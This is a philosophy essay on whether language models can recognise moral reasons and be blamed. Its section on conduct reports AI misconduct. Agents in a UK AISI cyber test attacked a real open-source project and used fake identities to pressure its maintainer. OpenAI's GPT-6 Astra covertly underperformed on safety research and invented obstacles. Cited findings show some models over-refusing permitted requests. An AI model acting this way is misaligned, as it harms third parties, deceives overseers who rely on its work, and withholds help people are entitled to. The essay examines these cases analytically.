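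In his analogy, Geppetto is building a scrawny cyborg boy called Pinocchio and expects bullies to pick on him. He gives Pinocchio a strong urge to resist them, because in the long run bullies will look for easier victims. Pinocchio doesn't experience this urge as a strategy, and he comes to believe that resisting bullies is good whatever the consequences. If someone tells him why Geppetto built him this way, he should stop relying on the urge as evidence for that belief, though he may still have good reason to go on resisting.

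Wiegman hasn't shown that retributivism is false, and he allows that people might do well to keep punishing according to desert if doing so has good effects. He also assumes the evolutionary story rather than proving it, and describes the game as "a pinch of evidence and a generous helping of illustration".

A retributivist could argue that wrongdoing connects anger to desert. Mara's lie makes the bookseller angry, and if retributivism is true, the same lie makes her deserve to suffer, so it would be no coincidence that his anger is a sign of desert. But we can treat his anger as a sign of desert only if we already know that lying makes people deserve to suffer. Otherwise, it is at most evidence that she lied.

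Wiegman's argument also applies only to intuitions that anger shapes. People who calmly consider the all-knowing judge may still think the wicked should fare worse. Perhaps their calm judgement ultimately comes from anger, but someone would have to show this.

### Whether debunking arguments go too far

Wiegman was trying to improve on the arguments of Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, who had used evolution to attack intuitions that conflict with consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. Guy Kahane and others worried that such arguments discredit too many beliefs. Evolution presumably also explains why people think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it seems to discredit the belief that pain is bad too, and then nobody has a reason to care whether punishment prevents pain.

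Wiegman answers that his argument doesn't count against every evolved feeling. Survival can be part of a good life, so a feeling that evolved because it helped people survive might be evidence of what is good for them. But a feeling that evolved because it had good results can't be evidence of a value that has nothing to do with results. I think this keeps his argument from extending to all our moral beliefs. It doesn't show that the others are safe from evolutionary objections, and Wiegman leaves that question open. If evolution undermines all our moral beliefs, it undermines forward-looking reasons for blame as much as desert.

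Others may object that this approach commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing, and he was right. A debunker can accept this, because chemists also had experimental evidence for the structure. A belief's origin matters more when the belief has no other support, as when someone thinks Mara deserves to suffer just because it seems so.

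Fitting principles to judgements about cases is a legitimate method. Linguists work out a language's grammar this way, from what its speakers find acceptable. But Rawls, who made the method famous in ethics, left out judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Anyone who follows him has to ask where a judgement came from before relying on it, so the method can include debunking arguments.

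Learning where a practice came from can also make it look better. Emilsson's dissertation offers a genealogy that supports blame. Such a genealogy generally identifies a need that people really have and shows how the practice meets it. If people need a way to protect themselves against each other's ill will, and blame provides one, knowing this gives them a reason to keep blaming. Because this reason concerns what blame does for people, Wiegman's argument doesn't undermine it, but the reason also doesn't show that anyone has basic desert. It depends on the need, so anyone extending it to language models would have to show that blaming them meets a need too.

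### Whether the wish to punish strengthens belief in free will

In *Free to punish*, Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. If so, people judge that Mara acted freely partly because they already want to punish her, even though that judgment is supposed to justify the punishment.

They reported five studies. In the first, according to the Yale Daily News, participants who read about a corrupt judge reported a stronger belief in free will than those who read about searching for a job. Students who heard that a classmate had cheated also expressed more belief in free will. In another study, reading about immoral behaviour lowered people's opinion of research that argues against free will. Belief in free will was also stronger in countries with more crime, though countries differ in many other ways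 that could explain this.

Monroe and Ysidron (2019) ran two exact replications and one close one. Thinking about wrongdoing didn't consistently change people's general belief in free will, but participants did again attribute more free will to a particular person who behaved immorally than to one who did something neutral. Monroe and Ysidron argued that people seem freer when they depart from a norm, whether the act is good, bad or merely strange, and that the effect has little to do with wanting to punish.

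Their explanation would make the belief look much more reasonable. If every inspector skips the test on a Friday, Mara's skipping it may reflect the job more than her, but if everyone else does the test, it is sensible to think the difference lies in her. Someone who reasons this way is drawing an inference from evidence and need not want to punish anyone.

In *Motivated Free Will Belief*, Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2021) replied with 14 new studies (4,014 participants) and three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The correlation between wrongdoing and the amount of free will people attributed to the wrongdoer was 0.25. For general belief in free will, it was 0.13, or 0.12 after they removed possible confounds. If there were no effect, a randomly chosen person who read about a wrong would score higher than one who read about something neutral half the time. Assuming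 equal groups and bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.25 raises that to about 64% of the time, and 0.13 raises it to about 57%.

There is evidence on both sides of the dispute about motives. Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, found that participants thought morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice than morally good ones. If only departure from a norm mattered, it isn't clear why saints should seem less free than tyrants. But *Are morally good actions ever free?* (Clark, Shniderman and colleagues, 2018) found that people consider good acts freer than neutral ones, which a wish to punish can't explain.

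Researchers have also tested whether weakening people's belief in free will changes how they behave. Genschow and colleagues (2022) pooled these experiments in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*. The manipulations changed people's answers on questionnaires about free will, but the apparent effects on behaviour came mostly from studies too small to be reliable. This is some evidence that how people punish doesn't depend heavily on their belief in free will, but the test is weak because the manipulations changed that belief only modestly.

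These results are a reason to be cautious when an angry person insists that the offender was obviously free, but they don't discredit the philosophical case for free will. The effects are small, so most of what people believe about free will must have other causes, and participants were giving their impressions rather than defending an argument.

### Searching for reasons to support what people already do

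Duffy's reader suspected that philosophers went looking for reasons to explain the convention. If so, the search could mislead them even if everyone was honest and caught most of the bad arguments.

In an invented example, philosophers propose ten reasons for holding people responsible, and only one is sound. They then look for objections and counterexamples. A sound reason survives this scrutiny 90% of the time, and an unsound one 20% of the time. On average, 0.9 sound reasons and 1.8 unsound ones survive, so only about one survivor in three is sound, even though scrutiny eliminated most of the unsound ones.

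The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Sound reasons among the ten | Unsound reasons that pass | Sound survivors | Unsound survivors | Share of survivors that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 1.8 | one in three |
| 4 | 20% | 3.6 | 1.2 | three in four |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.45 | two in three |

Suppose that none of the ten reasons is sound. If each still has a 20% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With one sound reason among the ten, the chance is about 99%. So finding a reason nobody has refuted is hardly any evidence that the practice is justified, since philosophers would very probably have one even if none were sound.

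People who want the practice to be justified are more likely to accept unsound reasons for it. They keep proposing new reasons after the old ones fail, which gives more unsound ones a chance to pass, and they may also go easy on arguments they like. If 40% of unsound reasons passed, only one in five of all the reasons that passed would be sound in the first case.

Philosophers don't all want the same answer. Sceptics about free will have long attacked these reasons and would be pleased to see them fail. Their scrutiny might reduce the pass rate for unsound reasons from 20% to 5%, though it helps less if they and their opponents share an intuition and so never question it.

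Nobody knows the real rates, and a philosopher who expects four of the ten reasons to be sound will reasonably trust the survivors much more than one who expects only one to be. Whatever the rates, the extension argument can't establish that a reason justifies blaming people. If someone picks a surviving reason at random in the first case and proves that language models have the feature it requires, there is still only a one-in-three chance that the reason is sound.

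### The retribution gap

When a machine causes harm, people may strongly want to blame someone even if nobody deserves blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicts that this will happen more often as robots do more of our work and cause more harm. People who are harmed look for a culprit to punish, but Danaher doubts that robots have the mental capacities that blame requires. The robots' makers will often not be culpable either, because machines that learn can behave in ways nobody intended or could reasonably foresee. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable target. Insurance or strict liability could still compensate the victims, but neither would give them anyone who deserved punishment.

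As evidence for the wish to punish, Danaher notes that all human societies punish and that people will punish norm-breakers at their own expense. In experiments, people also pay more attention to how blameworthy an offender was than to what would prevent further offences. He worries that frustrated victims will turn on scapegoats or lose faith in the law. He admits that a strict retributivist could deny that there is a gap, since no one who deserves punishment is escaping it.

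Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people respond to such a case. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany, having excluded the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering too fast. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

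Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) But the AI's average moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale in the US and Germany, and not reliably different from the middle in Japan. Participants blamed the general more when he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft gives the overall difference for pilot and general together as 0.16, which could easily be chance. People seem to have spread responsibility differently when a machine was involved, without assigning less of it.

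Kneer and Christen take this to support Danaher's prediction, but it only partly does. They asked participants who was responsible, not whether they wanted the AI or the general to suffer. A participant could think the general was answerable for sending an unreliable machine and still not want retribution. They also used only one story, and it described the AI in a way that practically encouraged participants to treat it as a decision-maker. In the draft, they also say that the evidence that people are natural retributivists is mixed.

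Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people will want retribution but, applying Wiegman's argument to robots, concludes that this desire is no evidence that anyone deserves punishment. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. People near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans belonging to Waymo, a different company, and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure the attackers wanted retribution, but if they did, they sought it against targets with no connection to the death.

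He recommends that people train themselves out of acting on the wish, for example by rehearsing the thought that if a robot causes harm and they can't identify anyone to blame, retribution is the wrong response. He leaves open that some other argument might justify punishment in such cases, but then we could use that argument to decide whom to punish, without needing the intuition.

Experiments with robots also provide evidence about what triggers blame. Danaher describes some in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing, and others in which they did so if it looked less human. He thinks responsibility should depend instead on whether the robot had the right capacities and used them. He warns that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies by designing robots that draw blame away from the company. A language model's persona would be easy to design this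 way. If clients blame the billing agent more readily once it has a name and an apologetic manner, their blame is poor evidence that it is responsible.

Danaher could reply that the wish still matters even if it isn't evidence of desert. If victims stop trusting the courts, that is a harm, and preventing it is a forward-looking reason to act. But a public inquiry or an apology from the company might satisfy victims just as well, and neither requires blaming the robot.

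The same caution applies to people who feel sure that machines can't be responsible. Kneer and Christen call it "theoretically uncontroversial" that holding autonomous systems morally responsible makes no sense, and they treat their participants' answers as misplaced blame. They may be right, but philosophers can also be confident for bad reasons, and Duffy's argument shows that the claim is no longer beyond dispute. Its defenders need to base it on what models lack rather than on how absurd it feels to blame them.

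### A test for any proposed reason

Before asking whether a reason for blame applies to a model, a reader can ask four questions about it:

1. Can you state the reason without assuming that people ought to blame one another?
2. Would people find it convincing even if it were false, because they are angry, for instance, or used to blaming, or stand to gain?
3. If so, what evidence for it is left when you set that conviction aside?
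4. Has anyone who wanted it to fail examined it, and how many other reasons did its supporters try first?

Angry people would probably believe that punishing cheats makes people cooperate even if it were false. But Fehr and Gächter recorded how much players invested in an experiment, and players invested far more when they could fine each other. This is good evidence that small fines increase cooperation among strangers in a laboratory, and weaker evidence that a manager's reprimand or a prison sentence does.

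The claim that Mara deserves to suffer does worse on the third question if the only reason given for it is that it seems obvious. A defender of basic desert needs an argument that could be accepted by someone who doesn't already feel that she deserves to suffer.

The client's fury over the billing agent's false report is good evidence that the report did some damage, but he would be just as furious if nobody had done anything wrong. The claim that somebody must be to blame because he is furious therefore fails at the third question.

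## Testing whether a model can recognise moral reasons and act on them

Scolding a stuck valve would be silly even if blame were generally justified, because a valve can't treat anything as a reason to open. Most justifications for holding people responsible require a target that can recognise reasons and act on them. We can get a good idea of which abilities matter by looking at the people we don't blame.

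### Whom people exempt, and why

Mara's friends could offer an excuse, such as the swapped labels or the manager's threat, or they could say that she was having delusions that week. Strawson sorts such pleas into two groups by how they change our attitudes. When we accept an excuse, we stop resenting the person for this injury, because we learn that she never showed the ill will or indifference we thought she had. We still expect goodwill from her in future. When we accept a plea like the one about delusions, we stop expecting goodwill, at least for a while, and lose the feelings that depend on that expectation.

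Those feelings belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, the ordinary stance of someone in a relationship with another person. They include resentment and gratitude for how others treat us, indignation at how others treat third parties, and guilt over how we treat others. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but none of these participant feelings. Strawson thinks we can fight or even negotiate with someone we see wholly objectively, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

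Besides young children, Strawson exempts people whose picture of the world is delusional, people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and people with no moral sense, who feel no guilt or obligation. He sees them all as incapable, to some degree, of ordinary adult relationships. We exempt them because of this incapacity, not because their behaviour was determined, since everyone's might be.

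So Strawson's grounds for exemption don't cover a language model merely because it computes what its weights make it compute. Two of his other grounds, that someone can't be reasoned with or lacks a moral sense, are harder to dismiss. A user can give a model an argument and get a different answer, which at least looks like reasoning with it. But a model can write a remorseful apology wherever one would fit, so the apology is little evidence of a moral sense. Strawson offers no procedure for settling such cases, since he was describing whom people exempt and didn't need to measure anyone's abilities.

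### Fischer and Ravizza's conditions

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed more exact conditions in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which an agent has over an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" means the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or a surgeon stimulating the agent's brain.

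Guidance control doesn't require that the agent could have done anything else. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines steering his car to the right without knowing that the faulty steering would have taken him right whatever he did. He still guides the car. He also thinks responsibility shouldn't depend on whether the laws of nature involve probabilities of 99% or 100%. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter whether a language model's software picks tokens at random or always takes the most probable one, so long as the process that leads to the model's actions responds to reasons.

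Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the two parts of moderate responsiveness:

- The mechanism is regularly receptive. There are possible situations in which the same mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises it. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- The mechanism is at least weakly reactive. There is at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

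The pattern matters because one success could be a fluke. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If she saw this but couldn't see that $6 million would also be too much, nobody could understand how she judged prices.

The standard for acting is lower because people often do what they know they shouldn't. If responsibility required acting on every sufficient reason, Mara's failure to test the valve would prove that she wasn't responsible for failing to test it. Fischer and Ravizza think it is enough that the mechanism reacts to a reason to do otherwise in one possible case. This is because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any of them.

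Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have left the house if it had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred passes their test, because the fact that he would have left in a fire shows that he could resist his urge to stay in. They call him responsible but are not inclined to blame him. On their view, being responsible makes someone a candidate for praise or blame, and whether he is blameworthy can depend on how strong a reason he needs before he acts.

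The mechanism must also be the agent's own. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a surgeon secretly changes the values of Mary, a committed supporter of abortion rights, so that she opposes abortion. Her new outlook responds to reasons, but they don't hold her responsible for acting on it until she takes responsibility for it, perhaps by finding out about the operation and accepting the result. Taking responsibility includes believing, not just saying, that one is an agent whose choices affect the world and a fair target for praise and blame.

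A developer gives a model its values without asking, much as the surgeon gave Mary hers. But the surgeon overrode values Mary already had, whereas a model has no settled outlook before its training. In this respect the model is more like a child, whose first values also come from other people.

The belief condition is harder to apply. Developers can train a persona to say that it takes responsibility for its mistakes or that it is only a tool, so neither statement is good evidence of what the model believes, if it believes anything. If such statements did count, a company could get its models exempted by training them to deny that they were agents. Fischer has since said that he could, if he had to, give up both the belief condition and the "all of a piece" claim and keep his main conclusions.

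### A test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of cases for a model that manages a company's files. The cases in each pair differ in one morally relevant fact that ought to decide what the model does. In one case a customer has asked the company to delete her old records, and in the other she has asked it to keep them because she needs them in court. The researchers ask the model whether deleting the records would be wrong. Separately, they tell it to clear out old files and watch what it does. Its judgement changes in 90 pairs and its action in 40. In another 100 pairs only the wording differs, and its judgement changes in 15.

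Those 15 changes are mistakes, but mistakes of that kind can't explain many of the 90. If the relevant fact changed the judgement in 88 pairs, and stray wording changed it in 15% of the other 12, the total would be about 90. So the model seems to respond to the relevant fact in nearly nine out of ten pairs.

The model's action changes in only 40 pairs, while its judgement changes in 90. Both change in 30 to 40 pairs, because up to 10 of the changes in action might occur where its judgement stays the same. The model therefore acts on the difference it recognises in 33% to 44% of the 90 pairs. These figures may be too high, because the researchers never checked how often wording alone changes what the model does. If wording changed its action 15% of the time too, the fact itself would explain only about 29 of the 40 changes.

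Fischer and Ravizza would still count the model as reactive if it changed its action even once for the right reason. It is probably receptive enough as well, provided its mistakes aren't bizarre. It would fail a stricter test that required it to act on, say, 80% of the moral reasons it recognises.

Todd and Tognazzini argue for a different kind of strictness, in which an agent must at least be able to recognise the particular reason it acted against. They imagine Tony, who can see that anybody else's pain is a reason not to slap them but can't see this about yours. Tony passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you. Similarly, the ten pairs in which the model's judgement stayed the same might all concern harm to people who aren't customers. The model would then be failing to recognise harm to that whole group as a reason, and a score of 90 wouldn't show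 this.

| Standard | What the agent must do | The imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Recognise reasons in a sensible pattern, and be able to act on at least one | Probably passes |
| Todd and Tognazzini's addition | Also be able to recognise the particular reason it acted against | Passes in most pairs, but may fail in about ten |
| Dependable action | Act on 80% of the moral reasons it recognises | Fails, with 44% at best |

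The lowest standard is easier to defend for people than for models. We tend to assume that someone who can resist one temptation could also have resisted another, though many philosophers doubt this. We have less reason to assume it about models, because their training rewards particular behaviour on particular kinds of task. A model might reliably act on moral reasons when it answers customers but rarely when it is trying to break into a computer. How often it acts on them in the relevant kind of task is therefore more informative than a single success in a different kind.

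### Evidence about judgement

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people in the United States. Where following a moral rule conflicted with getting the better outcome, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did. A second study found a severe version of the wording problem. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the researchers reversed the question. A model that answers "no" to both "Should Mara report her brother?" and "Should Mara keep quiet about her brother?" isn't basing its answers on Mara's situation. The biases probably came from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, judging by the researchers' comparison of models with and without it.

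Models have changed a great deal since then, and the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the best ones now probably reason about morality better than the median person. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes several experiments from his laboratory. In one, his group generated more than 4,000 short cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each. The models still picked out much the same facts when the group added irrelevant detail, chat transcripts or deliberate distractions, although a very small model did badly.

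Another team asked philosophers to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models' analyses scored only about 60% to 70% on those criteria. Nobody knew how well people would have scored, so Lazar's group gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. The models scored as high as 89% by the same method. Lazar concludes that models can already reason well about a single written case, or soon will be able to.

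Models do worse when their judgements have to fit together. Lazar's group wrote 100 series of seven statements, with each statement in a series describing more of the same good or bad thing, such as a treatment saving more patients. Models had to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If a model gives weight to the number of patients, it should pick the treatment more often as the number rises. A model with only pretraining scored 10% for consistency, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. A model that favours saving 1,000 patients over some alternative, but not saving 10,000, resembles the concertgoer who balks at paying $5 million but not $6 million. Lazar warns that these forced choices aren't meant to predict what models do in practice.

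*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) used dilemmas to argue more directly that models have limited free will. Porter counted a model as responsive to reasons if it revised its judgement when new factors came up, and turned sampling off so that chance couldn't explain the revisions. But the new factors included social pressure, and someone who changes her moral judgement under pressure may be failing to respond to reasons, so a useful test has to include facts that shouldn't change the answer.

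Lazar's group also asked models to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and included control cases in which a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok, from xAI, helped with harmless requests but also with many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they too refused some requests they should have helped with. Lazar attributes these errors to training rather than to an inability to understand the difference. If he is right, the models failed to act on reasons they could recognise. He also says that his laboratory has mostly studied whether models can recognise reasons, rather than whether they are disposed to act on them.

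### Evidence about conduct

A gap between judgement and action isn't always a failure. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some of them with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide by behaviour. The gap grew when the models reasoned at greater length.

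Hosseini and colleagues think it more likely that the models hold a stable moral view, on which patients can be responsible for their habits without losing their claim to treatment, than that the models ignored a reason they recognised. The two answers alone can't settle which explanation is right, so to measure reactivity, researchers need to compare what a model does with what it thinks it ought to do overall.

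An incident in July 2026 is closer to a clear case of recognising a moral reason and acting against it. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute was testing whether agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was causally responsible for the attack on the project. The institute says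 that no harm resulted.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This didn't lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked the model about the attack separately, its answer was often that attacking would be harmful.

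The most obvious excuse is that the model thought this was only an exercise, which belongs to Strawson's first group. The replays weaken this excuse because correcting the supposed mistake made no difference, but they don't rule it out, since the model may not have believed the correction. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often described the situation as a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the decrease came from concern for the target.

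Mythos 5 appears to have recognised a good reason not to attack and attacked anyway. But it gave its judgement outside the task. During the attack it may have registered the harm and carried on, which would make it like Mara. Or the harm may never have come up, because everything in its context was about getting the code accepted. That would make it more like Tony, with a blind spot that appears only during a certain kind of work, and Todd and Tognazzini would ask whether it could have noticed the harm at all. Researchers could look for evidence in the model's written reasoning, or stop a run just before the attack and ask the model the same question.

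OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. OpenAI found essentially no such gap in its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors.

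Here a moral consideration may have changed what a model did, an effect the institute's replays failed to show. If Astra did less because of its doubts, it was at least weakly reactive. But OpenAI didn't find the exact cause of the gap and reports only that it grew during reinforcement learning. The safety framing could have produced the doubts and the poor work separately. Even if the doubts were the cause, Astra acted on only some of its reasons. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. An inspector who objects to an order and secretly carries it out badly may be right about the order, but she has still deceived her employer.

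These findings don't show that current models fail Fischer and Ravizza's test. A model that refuses to help someone stalk a former partner because of the danger has already done what weak reactivity requires. But the findings do count against treating reactivity as uniform, because whether a model acts on a reason seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Whether a model's conduct can show ill will

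People hold it against Mara that she recognised a reason and ignored it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think we can hold similar conduct against some AI systems, in the attributability sense. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he finds a man lying in the road, sees that nobody is watching and that stopping would delay him, and runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit, detects the same facts and does the same. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, so why wouldn't Tesber's act show that Tesber is ruthless too?

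They argue as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an action if a desire for something wrong or bad explains it, or if the lack of a desire for something right or good explains it.
2. Some AI systems can have desires.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, and this explains why it ran the man over.
4. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

They take the first step from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, and support the second by considering four theories of desire. On the first theory, wanting profit means being disposed to do whatever one represents as bringing profit, and Tesber clearly has that disposition. On the second, it means having an internal state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and designers can give a machine a state with that function. On the third, the reward theory, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning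 system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. Many AI systems learn in roughly this way. Only the fourth theory, which ties desire to feelings such as pleasure, leaves open whether a machine can have desires.

The third step needs care, because a missing thing explains an outcome only if it could easily have been there and would have made a difference. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill. A toddler or a dog could not so easily have had one, so Altehenger and colleagues think their view doesn't make them blameworthy.

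Oddly, this makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on how easily someone else could have changed it, so the same taxi with software that nobody could alter might not be blameworthy. As a fallback, Altehenger and colleagues argue that blaming toddlers in this sense wouldn't be so bad, because it involves only judging an agent negatively and disapproving of its conduct, without anger or punishment.

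Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot is like a manipulated person, because engineers choose its character. Altehenger and colleagues reply that if a bad childhood or an evil neuroscientist had made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to sanction him, but he would still be ruthless. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the ruthlessness was his own, but they were explaining when someone is a fair target for the reactive attitudes.

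None of these examples is a language model. Tesber has one goal, so it is easy to say what it doesn't care about. Mythos 5 often said that the attack would be harmful, so one would have to argue that it lacked a strong enough concern for strangers while it was working on a cyberattack. The lower attack rate of newer Claude models gives this argument a little support because it suggests that Anthropic could have made Mythos 5 more careful. But if those models held back only because they suspected a test, the lower rate doesn't show that they care more.

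The reward theory is also harder to apply to language models than to Tesber. Learning signals normally don't change a language model's weights once it is in use, and the grader that scored its attempts in training was often a separate program. A defender could say that training left the model with lasting dispositions and that these are its desires, but that reply relies on the first theory rather than the reward theory.

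Strawson exempts people with no moral sense, whereas Altehenger and colleagues hold that a lack of moral concern makes Tesber blameworthy. The two views are compatible if there are several kinds of responsibility, because we can call an act ruthless without resenting the agent. They are harder to reconcile if, as Angela Smith thinks, there is only one kind.

### Keshet's case against models as agents

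To call a model ruthless is to assume that it wants things and represents the world to itself. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects this assumption. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for.
2. This requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take actions as one's own.
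3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models, which include most language models, lack both of the things in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog and means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, it has malfunctioned. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. He supports the first step of his argument by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. He supports the second step with the example of a promise, which the person who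 makes it can later recognise as kept or broken.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Keshet relies on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough to understand them. He adds that models trained only on text connect words just to other words, and that models also trained on images still draw mostly on text. He also argues that nothing in the calculation gives the model a point of view from which to endorse or disown its output. Sampling a token introduces chance, which is different from choosing. Fischer would agree with this point, since his account of control doesn't depend on chance.

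Keshet also claims that "sampling is not used during training", and that a model therefore learns only to predict human text and never learns from its own output. This is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning.

A common training method works roughly like this. The model samples eight attempts at a programming task, and a grader runs the code. Two attempts pass and score 1, while six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. The training software subtracts this average from each score, giving the passing attempts a weight of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Without sampling, all eight attempts would normally be the same, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

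So models learn from their own sampled attempts, and some of what they learn depends on whether code works, not only on how people use words. This weakens Keshet's claim that a model's competence comes only from statistical patterns in language, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. He can reply that a grader outside the model picks out the good attempts, and that learning from someone else's scores isn't the same as endorsing an answer. Sampling an answer still isn't choosing one, but his argument can't rely on his claim about where a model's competence comes from.

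Keshet answers four objections. The first comes from Daniel Dennett's idea that a system counts as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires helps us predict it. Keshet replies that useful predictions don't make the beliefs meaningful to the system itself. Dennett doesn't accept the distinction between intrinsic and derived aboutness, but this is a fair reply for anyone who does.

The second objection comes from functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet answers that behaving like a person doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is only a partial answer, because the roles functionalists have in mind usually include the effects of inner states on one another as well as on behaviour. Settling whether a model's states play the right roles would require evidence about what goes on inside it.

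In reply to compatibilists, he agrees that freedom doesn't require indeterminism but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern models. Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether the process would recognise sufficient reasons in a sensible range of cases and could act on one. A process built from learned statistics might do both, so being governed by correlations doesn't by itself rule out responding to reasons. Similarly, we can describe Mara's decision as neurons firing, but that doesn't show that she ignored her reasons.

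Finally, Keshet says that models can produce moral arguments without being bound by them. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking one in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Lazar's ladders give this some support, because even the best models were inconsistent in at least a fifth of cases. But models became much more consistent with training, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that models can never have commitments.

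Keshet's case relies on Searle's argument, which Altehenger and colleagues mention only to say that they find it unconvincing. The dispute depends on what it takes for a state to mean something to the system that has it. If the state only has to guide what the system does, whether or not anyone interprets it, an agent may have such states when it keeps track of the maintainer who has to approve its code and plans around him. A thermometer wouldn't, because its reading does nothing until somebody looks at it. If the state has to mean something in the agent's own experience, the question is whether models are conscious, and researchers can't answer that by counting how often a model's judgements and actions change.

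## Testing reasons that rest on desert

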